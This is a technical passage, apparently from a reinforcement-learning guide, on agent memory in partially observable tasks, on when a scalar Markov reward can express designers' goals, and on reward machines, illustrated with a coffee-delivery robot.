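As in the tiger puzzle, a belief can retain information from old evidence without storing the evidence itself. In a variant of the earlier example, the customer still changes door with probability 0.9, but the robot now misses her on one in five visits to the door where she is. It first sees her at A, and on each later trip it goes to the door where she is more likely to be.

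| Trip | Door tried | Customer seen | Chance she is at A next time | Chance she is at B next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | B | No | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | A | No | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Before trip 2, the robot gives B a probability of 0.9. The chance that she is at B and the robot overlooks her is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that she is at A is 0.1. After seeing nobody, the robot believes she is at B with probability 0.18/0.28 = 0.64. She then switches doors with probability 0.9, so the probability that she is at B on the next trip is 0.39.

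After trip 3 the robot should try door A again, although it has just found nobody there. If it had seen her at B immediately before that trip, the better choice would be B. The last trip alone is no longer enough, but one probability still summarises everything relevant. In general, the update for a belief b after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P(s′, o | s, a) / Σ_s Σ_s″ b(s) P(s″, o | s, a)

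where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

P is the probability of each next state and observation. Here it combines the customer's habits with the rate at which the robot overlooks her. Sinha and Mahajan note that even approximately tracking a belief is computationally demanding for the small processors in many robots.

If P is unknown, a recurrent neural network can learn the update rule f from data. It stores a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it at each step, so the computation per step does not grow with the length of the history. The widely used LSTM and GRU designs have learned gates that control how much of the old list to keep. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that carefully tuned recurrent agents are a strong baseline on many POMDPs, but notes that their learned memory is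 often hard to analyse.

A transformer keeps the past observations themselves and uses a mechanism called attention to learn which ones to use for the current decision. This makes it easier to use a single event from long ago, which a recurrent network would have to preserve through every update in between. But standard attention compares every stored observation with every other, so doubling the history quadruples the number of comparisons. The 7,200 images that the coffee robot records in two hours would require about 52 million comparisons.

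### Memory that predicts

Training a network to remember requires a definition of a good memory. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give one. They call an agent state an information state if it meets two conditions:

E[Rₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Aₜ] = r̂(Zₜ, Aₜ)

Pr(Zₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Aₜ) = P̂(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ)

where Hₜ is the full history. The agent state must predict the expected reward as well as the full history does, and it must predict its own next value equally well. If both hold, the best policy based on the agent state is as good as the best policy based on everything that has happened. A belief meets both conditions, and so does the customer's last door in the original two-door problem.

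The agent state may also meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε_r be the error in the predicted reward and δ the error in the predicted next agent state. An agent that plans as if its predictions were exact then loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ε_r + γ δ ρ(V)]

where ρ(V) measures how much the estimated value varies between agent states. For the robot without memory, ε_r is 0.4. Its single agent state never changes and so predicts itself perfectly, which makes δ zero. The bound is 2 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 8. That is still twice the real loss of 4, but unlike the earlier bound of 40 it lies within the range of possible values.

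The same calculation shows why both conditions are necessary. A memory that stores nothing is perfectly predictable, so only the reward error shows that it is useless. In practice, designers often replace the second condition with the stricter requirement that the agent state predict the next observation. This guards against empty memories and is easy to train, because the agent receives the correct answer one step later.

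Sinha and Mahajan build this into a recurrent agent by adding a penalty of λε_r² + (1 − λ)δ² during training, where λ sets the balance between predicting rewards and predicting what comes next. On a benchmark of small grid-world puzzles, the penalty significantly improved both a Q-learning agent and an actor-critic agent in the larger, more complicated puzzles. It did not measurably improve a method whose value estimator already had access to the simulator's true state during training, perhaps because the true state provides much of the same guidance.

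Chandak and colleagues trained a memory to predict the next observation and gave that memory to a standard deep Q-network as input. They tested the agent on CartPole and a hill-climbing car, both with velocities hidden, and on a random walk whose drift depends on the remainder when the sum of all past positions is divided by ten. The agent learned to solve all three tasks, while the same kind of Q-network given only the current observation learned nothing significant.

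The evidence for learned memory is weaker than it looks, because each comparison uses a single run and none includes a short stack of two or three observations. In Mysore's CartPole experiment, a short stack was enough to replace the hidden velocities. Even in the random walk, the last two positions and the action between them are enough to work out the remainder. A team should compare a learned memory with a short stack before adopting it.

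### Memory that earns reward

Kar and colleagues regard prediction as an indirect way to train the memory, so they train it directly for reward. Their agent has two parts, each with its own network. The memory rule ν chooses the next agent state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation. The control policy φ then chooses an action from the agent state. Both choices are random, and training adjusts their probabilities.

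The method treats writing to memory as another kind of action. If a run goes well after the agent stores a certain symbol, training makes it more likely to store that symbol in the same situation. Kar and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected return J, the direction in which to change the networks' parameters, is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ × (∇ log ν(Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) + ∇ log φ(Aₜ | Zₜ)) ]

where Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the run. The probability of a run is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on the networks' parameters. The agent therefore needs no model, even if every response depends on the entire past.

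For example, suppose the robot has just found the customer at A. It stores symbol 1 with probability 0.5, and with symbol 1 stored, it goes to B with probability 0.6. It does both and earns a total reward of 7 in the rest of the run. With the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the gradient is 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.5 for the score of storing symbol 1 and 7 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.8 for the score of going to B. Both choices become more likely. Everything else the robot stored or did earlier in a successful run also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. The gradient estimates are therefore noisy, and only averaging over many runs separates the useful choices from the rest.

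Kar and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' approach, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, which measure prediction errors in different ways. They used five simulated tasks:

- a maze with 11 positions but only 7 distinct observations
- a hallway in which the agent sees only the nearby walls
- a treatment problem with hidden toxicity and resistance
- a machine with hidden wear
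- CartPole with the velocities visible and the positions hidden

Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. The reward-trained memory did better than the other two methods on all five tasks, both in average learning curves and in the median of the seeds' best results.

Each best result is the highest of about 100 evaluations, which somewhat favors a method whose performance fluctuates. The new method's curves fluctuated more, especially in the maze and the hallway. The average curves do not have this problem. More importantly, Kar and colleagues did not test an ordinary recurrent network trained for reward, which would be the closest rival. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of training memory for reward from the benefit of their particular kind of memory.

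Their guarantee is also limited. Training approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, but this may not be the best policy. The main term in the bound scales as H³·⁵/√K, where H is the length of a run and K is the number of runs. Doubling the length would require 128 times as many runs for the same guarantee, although actual training may need far fewer.

### Should memory predict or earn?

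Training a small memory to predict observations can fill it with details that don't help the agent earn reward. Suppose a lamp beside the coffee machine stays on for two trips and then off for two, and the robot can store only one bit besides the current image. If it stores the lamp's previous setting, it can predict the next setting with certainty. If it stores the customer's last door, it can predict her next position with 90% confidence. Storing the lamp's setting removes a full bit of uncertainty about the next observation, while storing the door removes only 0.53 of a bit. A memory trained purely to predict observations will therefore store the lamp's setting, and the robot will earn 5. It could earn 9 with a memory trained for reward, which can store the door instead.

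Training for reward has the opposite weakness when rewards are sparse. If the robot were rewarded only after finding the customer on ten trips in a row, it would learn almost nothing early in training about what to remember. A predictive memory could still learn the customer's habit from the result of each trip.

A predictive memory is also easier to reuse if the designers later change the reward, because a memory trained for the old reward may have discarded information the new one requires. This matters for a team that adds memory before settling on a reward.

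The disagreement is narrower in theory than in practice. Subramanian and colleagues' original conditions do not require the robot to predict the lamp. Remembering the customer's last door meets them exactly, because that is enough to predict the reward and the memory's own next value. The problem comes only from the stricter condition that the memory should predict every observation, and giving more weight to predicting rewards would reduce it. Sinha and Mahajan mention a contrary argument that an agent which already learns Q-values gains nothing from predicting rewards separately, so only the other prediction term is worth keeping.

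The experimental results are also consistent with each other. The grid-world results show that adding prediction helps a recurrent agent that also learns from reward. Kar and colleagues' results show that a memory trained for reward can beat one shaped by prediction on small tasks. A reasonable starting point is to train the memory on reward and add a prediction penalty if learning is slow. The team can then reduce the penalty and check whether the return rises. A larger penalty makes sense when rewards are rare or likely to change, and a smaller one when memory is tight and the observations are full of irrelevant detail.

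### Long histories and false patterns

A longer history gives the agent more evidence, but also more coincidences to learn from. This problem is well known in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. *VPWEM* (Lei, Liang et al., 2026) describes "copycat" policies, which use the history to repeat the previous action. If a person steering the coffee robot changes the command once in twenty steps, a policy that always repeats the last command matches the demonstration 95% of the time, but it will never get a stationary robot moving.

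Reinforcement learning gives some protection, because a robot that never moves earns no reward. But an agent can learn patterns that exist only in its training environment. If simulated customers always order in the same sequence, a robot with a long memory can learn the sequence and ignore the raised mugs, so it will score perfectly in the simulator but fail in the office. A robot that sees only the current image could not learn the sequence so easily.

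Lei and colleagues measured how history length affected an imitation-learning policy in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to unload a dishwasher into a dresser. They compared this policy with their own system, VPWEM, which keeps the two latest observations and uses a small transformer to compress older ones into two short lists of numbers. They train the transformer together with the system's policy.

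| Memory | Time to compute actions (s) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 observations | 0.17 | 46.1% |
| Last 16 observations | 0.27 | 49.1% |
| Last 64 observations | 0.44 | 49.6% |
| Last 128 observations | 0.72 | 40.4% |
| VPWEM | 0.22 | 58.3% |

Giving the policy 64 observations instead of 4 made it more than twice as slow and raised its success rate by only 3.5 percentage points. With 128 observations, the success rate was lower than with 4.

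More capacity did not reliably help either. On a task in which the robot must remember where a block started, enlarging the internal state of a competing recurrent-style model raised its success from 42% to 47%, then lowered it to 34%. VPWEM reached 65% with one compressed summary and one recent observation. To check what the summaries contained, Lei and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the starting observation from them. Its error was about a twentieth of that from recent observations alone, although the advantage shrank to a quarter after 400 steps.

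Other recent systems use large vision-language models, which process images and text together, to pick out important past images or describe the next subgoal in words. In Lei and colleagues' tests, two such systems stored enough information to identify which cup hid a ball, but not enough for the task that depended on the block's starting position. Each query to the large model also took about 0.9 seconds. On tasks where the current observation was almost sufficient, VPWEM did about as well as policies without its long-term memory.

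They also tested VPWEM on a physical robot that had to put a roll of packing tape back on the plate it came from. This is a fair test of memory because once the tape is off its plate, nothing in view shows where it belongs. After learning from 180 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 67% of 30 trials, compared with 37% for the same kind of policy without long-term memory. Computing each group of actions took 79 milliseconds with the long-term memory and 72 without it. The size of the gain in success rate is uncertain because the robot was tested on only one task, with 30 trials.

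A team can test whether its agent uses memory for the right reason by changing the history while keeping the current observation the same. If engineers erase the coffee robot's record of open orders and its return does not fall, the robot is not using that record. They can also reorder the simulated customers to check whether the robot has memorised the sequence. If it has, it will drive to the wrong desks, whereas a robot that remembers who is waiting will still serve them.

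## Checking whether a reward can express the task

Even an agent with enough memory will fail if no reward can express what its designers want. A team can check for this before choosing reward values, because researchers know a good deal about which tasks a reward can express.

The usual assumption is that a reward can express any task. Richard Sutton gave this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, its standard form in 2004. According to Sutton, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to making the sum of the rewards an agent receives over time as large as possible on average, where each reward is a scalar (a single number).

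Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Its meaning comes from the preferences it represents, so two rewards that rank everything in the same order mean the same thing. The hypothesis is therefore a claim about preferences, and it fails if designers can reasonably hold preferences that no reward reproduces.

### Five conditions on what the designers want

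*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of histories. Because the same policy can lead to different histories, the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which give each history a probability. The paper proves that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

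Completeness means that the designers can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this excludes goals that people consider incomparable. For example, the coffee robot's designers may be unable to say how many late coffees are as bad as one photograph of a confidential document. This differs from indifference, because if they were indifferent between the photograph and some number of late coffees, adding one more late coffee would make them prefer the photograph.

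Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One person rarely breaks this rule on reflection, but a committee can. Suppose three managers vote on whether the robot should be quiet, fast or cheap to run. The first ranks the options quiet, fast, cheap; the second ranks them fast, cheap, quiet; and the third ranks them cheap, quiet, fast. The committee then prefers quiet to fast, fast to cheap, and cheap to quiet, each by two votes to one.

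Independence means that a preference between two options survives when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. A limit on an average breaks this axiom. Suppose the designers want as many deliveries as possible, with at most one spill a day on average:

| Plan | Average deliveries | Average spills | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast | 60 | 2 | No |
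| Toss a coin: careful or switched off | 20 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: fast or switched off | 30 | 1 | Yes |

The designers prefer the careful option to the fast one. But if a coin toss might switch the robot off, they prefer the fast option, because it then meets the limit and delivers more than the careful one.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers preferences that violate continuity because one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. The paper shows that representing these preferences takes two numbers, which the agent compares in order. The agent first minimises the chance of the terrible outcome, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

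If avoiding scalds took absolute priority over deliveries, the robot would have to stay parked forever, even if parking lowered the risk of scalding someone by only one in a trillion. Few designers want that. Designers who would accept one scald per million deliveries have preferences that satisfy continuity, and a reward function can express them with a scald penalty about a million times the reward for one delivery.

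Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Let u be the value of a history or lottery, and let t·A mean that step t happens and then A follows. The axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. The coffee task breaks this axiom if the state does not record orders. After someone raises a mug, making a cup is better than doing nothing, and after a step with no raised mug it is worse.

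If all five axioms hold, the designers can calculate the reward from their comparisons. They use break-even mixtures to find the value u(t) of each step t on its own and the value u(t·t) of the same step twice in a row. The reward is u(t), and the discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If one delivery is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. This discount may differ from step to step, whereas most algorithms use one fixed γ. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a stricter version of the axiom that requires the same discount for every step.

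### Describing a task by its behaviour

Designers seldom think in lotteries and are more likely to describe the behaviour they want. If they want exactly one policy, a reward that expresses it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by giving the agent +1 when it takes the action that the policy would take and −1 otherwise. But this requires the designers to know the right action in every state, and if they know that, they have little need for reinforcement learning.

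Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give another reason why a reward should do more than identify the best policy. Training rarely finds that policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore consider three richer ways to define a task:

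- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- an order on policies, such as great, good and unacceptable, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, or a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right.

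The reason is easiest to see if the agent may start in any cell. If all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell. A policy that takes an optimal action everywhere is itself optimal, so zigzagging gets as much reward as going straight. Adding the previous direction to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the agent repeats it.

Abel and colleagues also give an example with only two states and two actions. Suppose the coffee robot visits the kitchen and the lounge in turn, and in each room it either leaves a spare cup (action 1) or does not (action 2). The designers want a spare cup in exactly one room. V₁₂ is the value of leaving a cup in the kitchen but not the lounge, and the values of the other three policies are named in the same way.

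The robot's actions do not affect which room comes next, so every policy visits the rooms equally often. Let k and l be the discounted numbers of visits to the kitchen and the lounge. Then

V₁₂ = k·R(kitchen, 1) + l·R(lounge, 2)

and the other values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because each side contains every reward exactly once. Now suppose that both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V\*. The right side is 2V\*, so the left side is too. Neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can exceed V\*, so both equal it. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

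If the designers want a cup in at least one room, a reward can't make the three acceptable policies equally good, for the same reason. A reward of 1 per cup does rank all three above leaving no cups, but the robot will prefer to leave two. If the designers don't mind that preference, they can use this reward. Abel and colleagues also allow this looser definition, which only requires every acceptable policy to rank above every unacceptable one, and it covers more tasks.

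Their proofs also contain a quick test for both definitions. If a reward can express the task, one can turn any acceptable policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The robot's task fails this test because changing "kitchen only" to "lounge only" this way requires passing through "both" or "neither", which are unacceptable.

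### Letting a program look for the reward

For a small task with known transition probabilities, a computer can settle the question. Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards.
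2. List the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and calculate ρ for them too.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbour to have a value at least ε lower.
4. Find the rewards, within some fixed range, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

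Checking the neighbours is enough because one can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal. The last policy before this path enters the acceptable set is a neighbour, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour. In the example with spare cups, the constraints require V₁₁ and V₂₂ each to be at least ε below V\*, but their sum must be 2V\*. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, which means that no suitable reward exists.

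Abel and colleagues ran this program on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. This shows that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases, but we can infer little from random sets about how often it affects tasks people care about.

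They also used the program to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the designed reward already contained detailed knowledge of how to act.

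The program runs in polynomial time, but its input can be huge. A robot with 4 actions and 20 states has about a trillion possible policies, and someone has to specify which are acceptable. The method is therefore most useful on a simplified version of a task, where if the check fails, a variable is often missing.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In an example adapted from Abel and colleagues, an agent starts at random in the kitchen or the lounge, and should choose action 1 in the kitchen and action 2 in the lounge. In one building, action 1 means stay and action 2 means switch rooms, so the acceptable policy ends up in the kitchen, and a reward for being there expresses the task. In another building, the actions have the opposite effects, so the policy ends up in the lounge and the reward has to favour that room instead. No reward that depends only on the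 room therefore works in both buildings.

Rewarding the correct action in each room would work in both environments. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for other rewards. A team that knows all the environments in advance can combine the constraints from each into one linear program, which finds a shared reward if one exists.

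### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that designers often want. The first involves several objectives, each with its own reward. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designers' ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also reproduces it.

For example, suppose the robot can make ten deliveries an hour, and the designers want the floor that gets fewer deliveries to get as many as possible. They prefer five deliveries to each of the two floors over ten to either one. If deliveries to the two floors have weights w₁ and w₂, the even split is worth 5w₁ + 5w₂. This is the average of 10w₁ and 10w₂, the values of the two one-floor plans, so it can't be higher than both.

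Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Many people would choose a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this with a utility function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward has a return equal to such a function of another Markov reward's return. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state does not include.

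A single reward can express a risk-averse goal, such as maximizing the expected square root of the return, if designers add the running total of reward to the state. With γ = 1, the new reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of that total, and these increases add up to the square root of the final return. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by David Silver and colleagues that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals as well as weighted combinations of objectives. Weighted combinations don't require a change to the state, but this kind of risk aversion generally requires a larger one.

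A penalty on variance is harder to express. Suppose the designers score a lottery by its mean minus four times its variance. A guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, but an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Replacing a guaranteed 0 with an even chance of 0 or 1 therefore lowers the score, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues attribute a similar example to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state. A larger state lets the agent remember what it has earned, but a reward still cannot reproduce the whole ranking, however much the agent remembers.

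Skalse and Abate call the last kind of task modal, because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot doesn't have to go back, but it must not enter a room whose door locks behind it. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward expresses a truly modal task in every environment. For any one building, designers can list the rooms with such doors and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the building, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. A team with a reliable map may not mind this, but it has to update the list whenever the locks change.

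Reinforcement learning can still handle many such tasks. Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for many multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks and for some modal ones.

### People with different discount factors

Even if each person's wishes fit a Markov reward, their combined wishes may not. Suppose two managers both value an immediate delivery at 1, but the patient one uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the impatient one uses γ = 0.5. Their combined value for a delivery after t steps is 0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ.

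| Steps until delivery | Patient manager | Impatient manager | Sum | Sum divided by the previous sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

A single discount factor would shrink the weight by the same proportion at every step. Here the weight shrinks to 0.70 of its previous value, then to 0.76, then to 0.81, so no single factor fits.

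*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that today's plan for tomorrow is still the best plan tomorrow, and that the combined preferences are indifferent between two options whenever all the individual preferences are. Under these assumptions, no Markov reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors, but a weighted sum works if the factors are equal.

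Pitis illustrates the harm with an agent that chooses between work and play. Work pays 0.3 per step with γ = 0.9, and play pays 0.5 per step with γ = 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

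To avoid this, the agent can multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. This requires adding only one number per objective to the state. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned.

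This repair is consistent but arguably unfair. After ten steps, the impatient manager's weight is about 0.001 and the patient manager's is 0.35, so the robot almost ignores the impatient manager, who may be just as impatient as on the first day. Pitis suggests letting the weights drift back towards their starting values. How fast they should drift depends on whose wishes should count, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

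### Can enough memory make any reward Markov?

Several of these repairs add something to the state, which suggests a general reply to all the impossibility results. If the state includes the whole history, every reward becomes Markov.

The reply is right about failures of the fifth axiom. If a ranking satisfies the other four, every history h has a value u(h), and the designers can reward a step t that follows h with u(h·t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the value of the complete history. But if the designers have cyclical preferences, or limit the average number of spills, no such u exists, however long the history is. History records only what happened, so it does not by itself show whether the robot could have left a room.

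Full histories also slow learning, just as long stacks of observations do. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. Bowling and colleagues add that the reward itself may be impossible to compute for an agent or an observer with limited memory. Designers should therefore look for the smallest addition to the state that works. The spare cups example needs one bit, and "always move the same direction" needs the previous direction. Reward machines are a systematic way to build such additions.

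The agent also needs any information the designers add to express the reward. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to calculate rewards from observations that the agent does not have. For example, an office server could use its log of orders to reward the coffee robot correctly for every cup. But if the robot's input does not include the orders and its memory cannot reconstruct them, it cannot tell when to make coffee. The reward is then Markov in the server's state, while the robot faces a POMDP. The information also has to be available after training, since a log that exists only in the simulator will not help in the office.

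### Questions to ask before writing numbers

A designer can go through the following questions with the people who want the system, using concrete pairs of outcomes.

| Question | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Are there two outcomes that we refuse to compare, or that we rank in a circle? | Settle the ranking first, or leave that choice to a person. |
| Does an earlier event change which of two futures we prefer? | Add the event to the state and check that the agent can observe or remember it. |
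| Is there a harm that we would not accept even at one chance in a billion? | Use ordered objectives, or enforce a limit outside the reward. |
| Do we want to cap an average, or help whoever is worst off? | Use a constrained or multi-objective method in place of a weighted sum. |
| Would we give up some average performance for certainty? | Write down the utility of the total and add the running total to the state, or use a risk-sensitive method. |
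| Does the task require the agent to keep an option open? | List the states that close the option, and make a new list for each site. |
| Do the people we serve discount the future differently? | Agree on one discount factor, or track a weight for each person. |
| Are two acceptable policies separated by unacceptable ones? | Look for a missing variable, and run the linear program on a small version of the task. |

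## Writing rewards that depend on earlier events

The coffee task from Gaon and Brafman needs a reward that counts a delivery only while an order is open.

Suppose a request for coffee arrives every 50 steps and the robot can deliver a cup every 10. If each delivery earns a reward of 1, the robot maximizes its reward by delivering five cups per request, four of them unwanted. A fixed penalty per cup doesn't solve this, because five cups still earn more than one if the penalty is below 1, and the robot stops making coffee if it is above 1. The reward has to depend on whether a delivery fills an outstanding request.

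| Reward rule | Five cups per request | One cup per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per delivery | 5 | 1 |
| 1 per delivery, −0.3 per cup made | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 per requested delivery | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per requested delivery, −0.3 per cup made | −0.5 | 0.7 |

*Total reward per request, without discounting.*

The third rule no longer rewards unwanted cups, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid them. The designers need the fourth rule, which makes the reward depend on the order and adds a small penalty.

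### A reward machine for the coffee task

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when relevant events happen, and the reward depends on its current state. The coffee task needs two machine states, "no order" and "order open", and two events, a request and a delivery. Leaving out the charge per cup, the complete reward machine is:

| Events in this step | In "no order" | In "order open" |
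|---|---|---|
| None | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Request | Go to "order open", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Delivery | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "no order", reward 1 |
| Both | Go to "order open", reward 0 | Stay, reward 1 |

The last row covers a request and a delivery in the same second. The designers have to decide whether the delivered cup can fulfill the new request. Here it can fulfill only an earlier one.

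A short run shows how the reward changes:

| Step | Event | Machine state before | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Delivery | No order | 0 | No order |
| 14 | Request | No order | 0 | Order open |
| 20 | Delivery | Order open | 1 | No order |
| 30 | Delivery | No order | 0 | No order |

The deliveries at steps 20 and 30 may look identical to the camera and involve the same action. One earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0 only because the machine state differs.

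### Why the reward becomes Markov

Research on such rewards predates reward machines. Gaon and Brafman credit Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) with the non-Markovian reward decision process, an MDP whose reward may depend on the entire history. In general, its reward function assigns a number to every possible sequence of states and actions. Because there are infinitely many sequences, later work concentrated on rewards with a finite description. Early methods added the missing variables to the state in advance, but they required complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, which a learning agent does not have.

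Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a definition suited to learning. A simple reward machine has:

- a finite set of machine states U, including an initial state u₀
- a set of terminal states F, which end the task and may be empty
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward

Here σ is the set of events that happen in one step. A separate labelling function L works out these events from the environment's state, the action and the next state. After every action, the reward machine makes three calculations:

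σ = L(s, a, s′)

u′ = δᵤ(u, σ)

r = δᵣ(u, σ)

In the more general version, each machine state selects an ordinary reward function instead of a number. The designers can use that function to subtract 0.3 from the reward whenever the robot makes a cup.

To see why the reward is now Markov, consider the probability of the next pair of states:

Pr(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = Pr(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

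The right-hand side contains nothing from before the current step, and the reward depends only on u, s, a and s′. The pair (s, u) is therefore a Markov state, so the usual guarantee for Q-learning holds if the algorithm stores a value for each combination of s, u and a.

This works only if the environment state s is already Markov. If something else the robot cannot see affects what happens next, the robot still needs the kinds of memory described earlier. The policy must also receive u as an input, as with the office server's log of orders.

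A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Machines with more states can also express rewards that depend on patterns in the history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions can describe those patterns. The patterns can include sequences, choices and loops. A machine with eleven states can count up to ten orders, but no machine with a finite number of states can count without limit.

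A reward machine can need many states even when it records little about the past. If each of the dozen desks may have an open order, a single machine needs 2¹² = 4,096 states to track them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) allows several reward machines to run in parallel and adds up their weighted rewards. The designers could then write twelve two-state machines, one for each desk, and give the policy twelve bits. The policy would still have 4,096 combinations to learn about, but people would have far less to write and check.

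### Using each experience more than once

A reward machine also helps the robot learn faster, because the learning algorithm can calculate what a step would have earned in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After the robot moves from s to s′, CRM does the following:

1. Find the events that happened in the step.
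2. For every machine state, look up the reward and next machine state that those events would have produced.
3. Train on all the resulting experiences, including the real one.

If the coffee robot delivers a cup when nobody has ordered one, ordinary Q-learning records only that the delivery received a reward of 0. CRM also records that the same delivery would have received a reward of 1 if an order had been open, so the robot learns something about filling orders before it has filled one.

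In a table-based problem, CRM still converges to the best policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on the environment responding the same way in every machine state. This could fail in the office if people accept coffee only when they have ordered it. A delivery made without an order would then be poor evidence of what happens after someone orders, unless the environment state showed whether an order was open.

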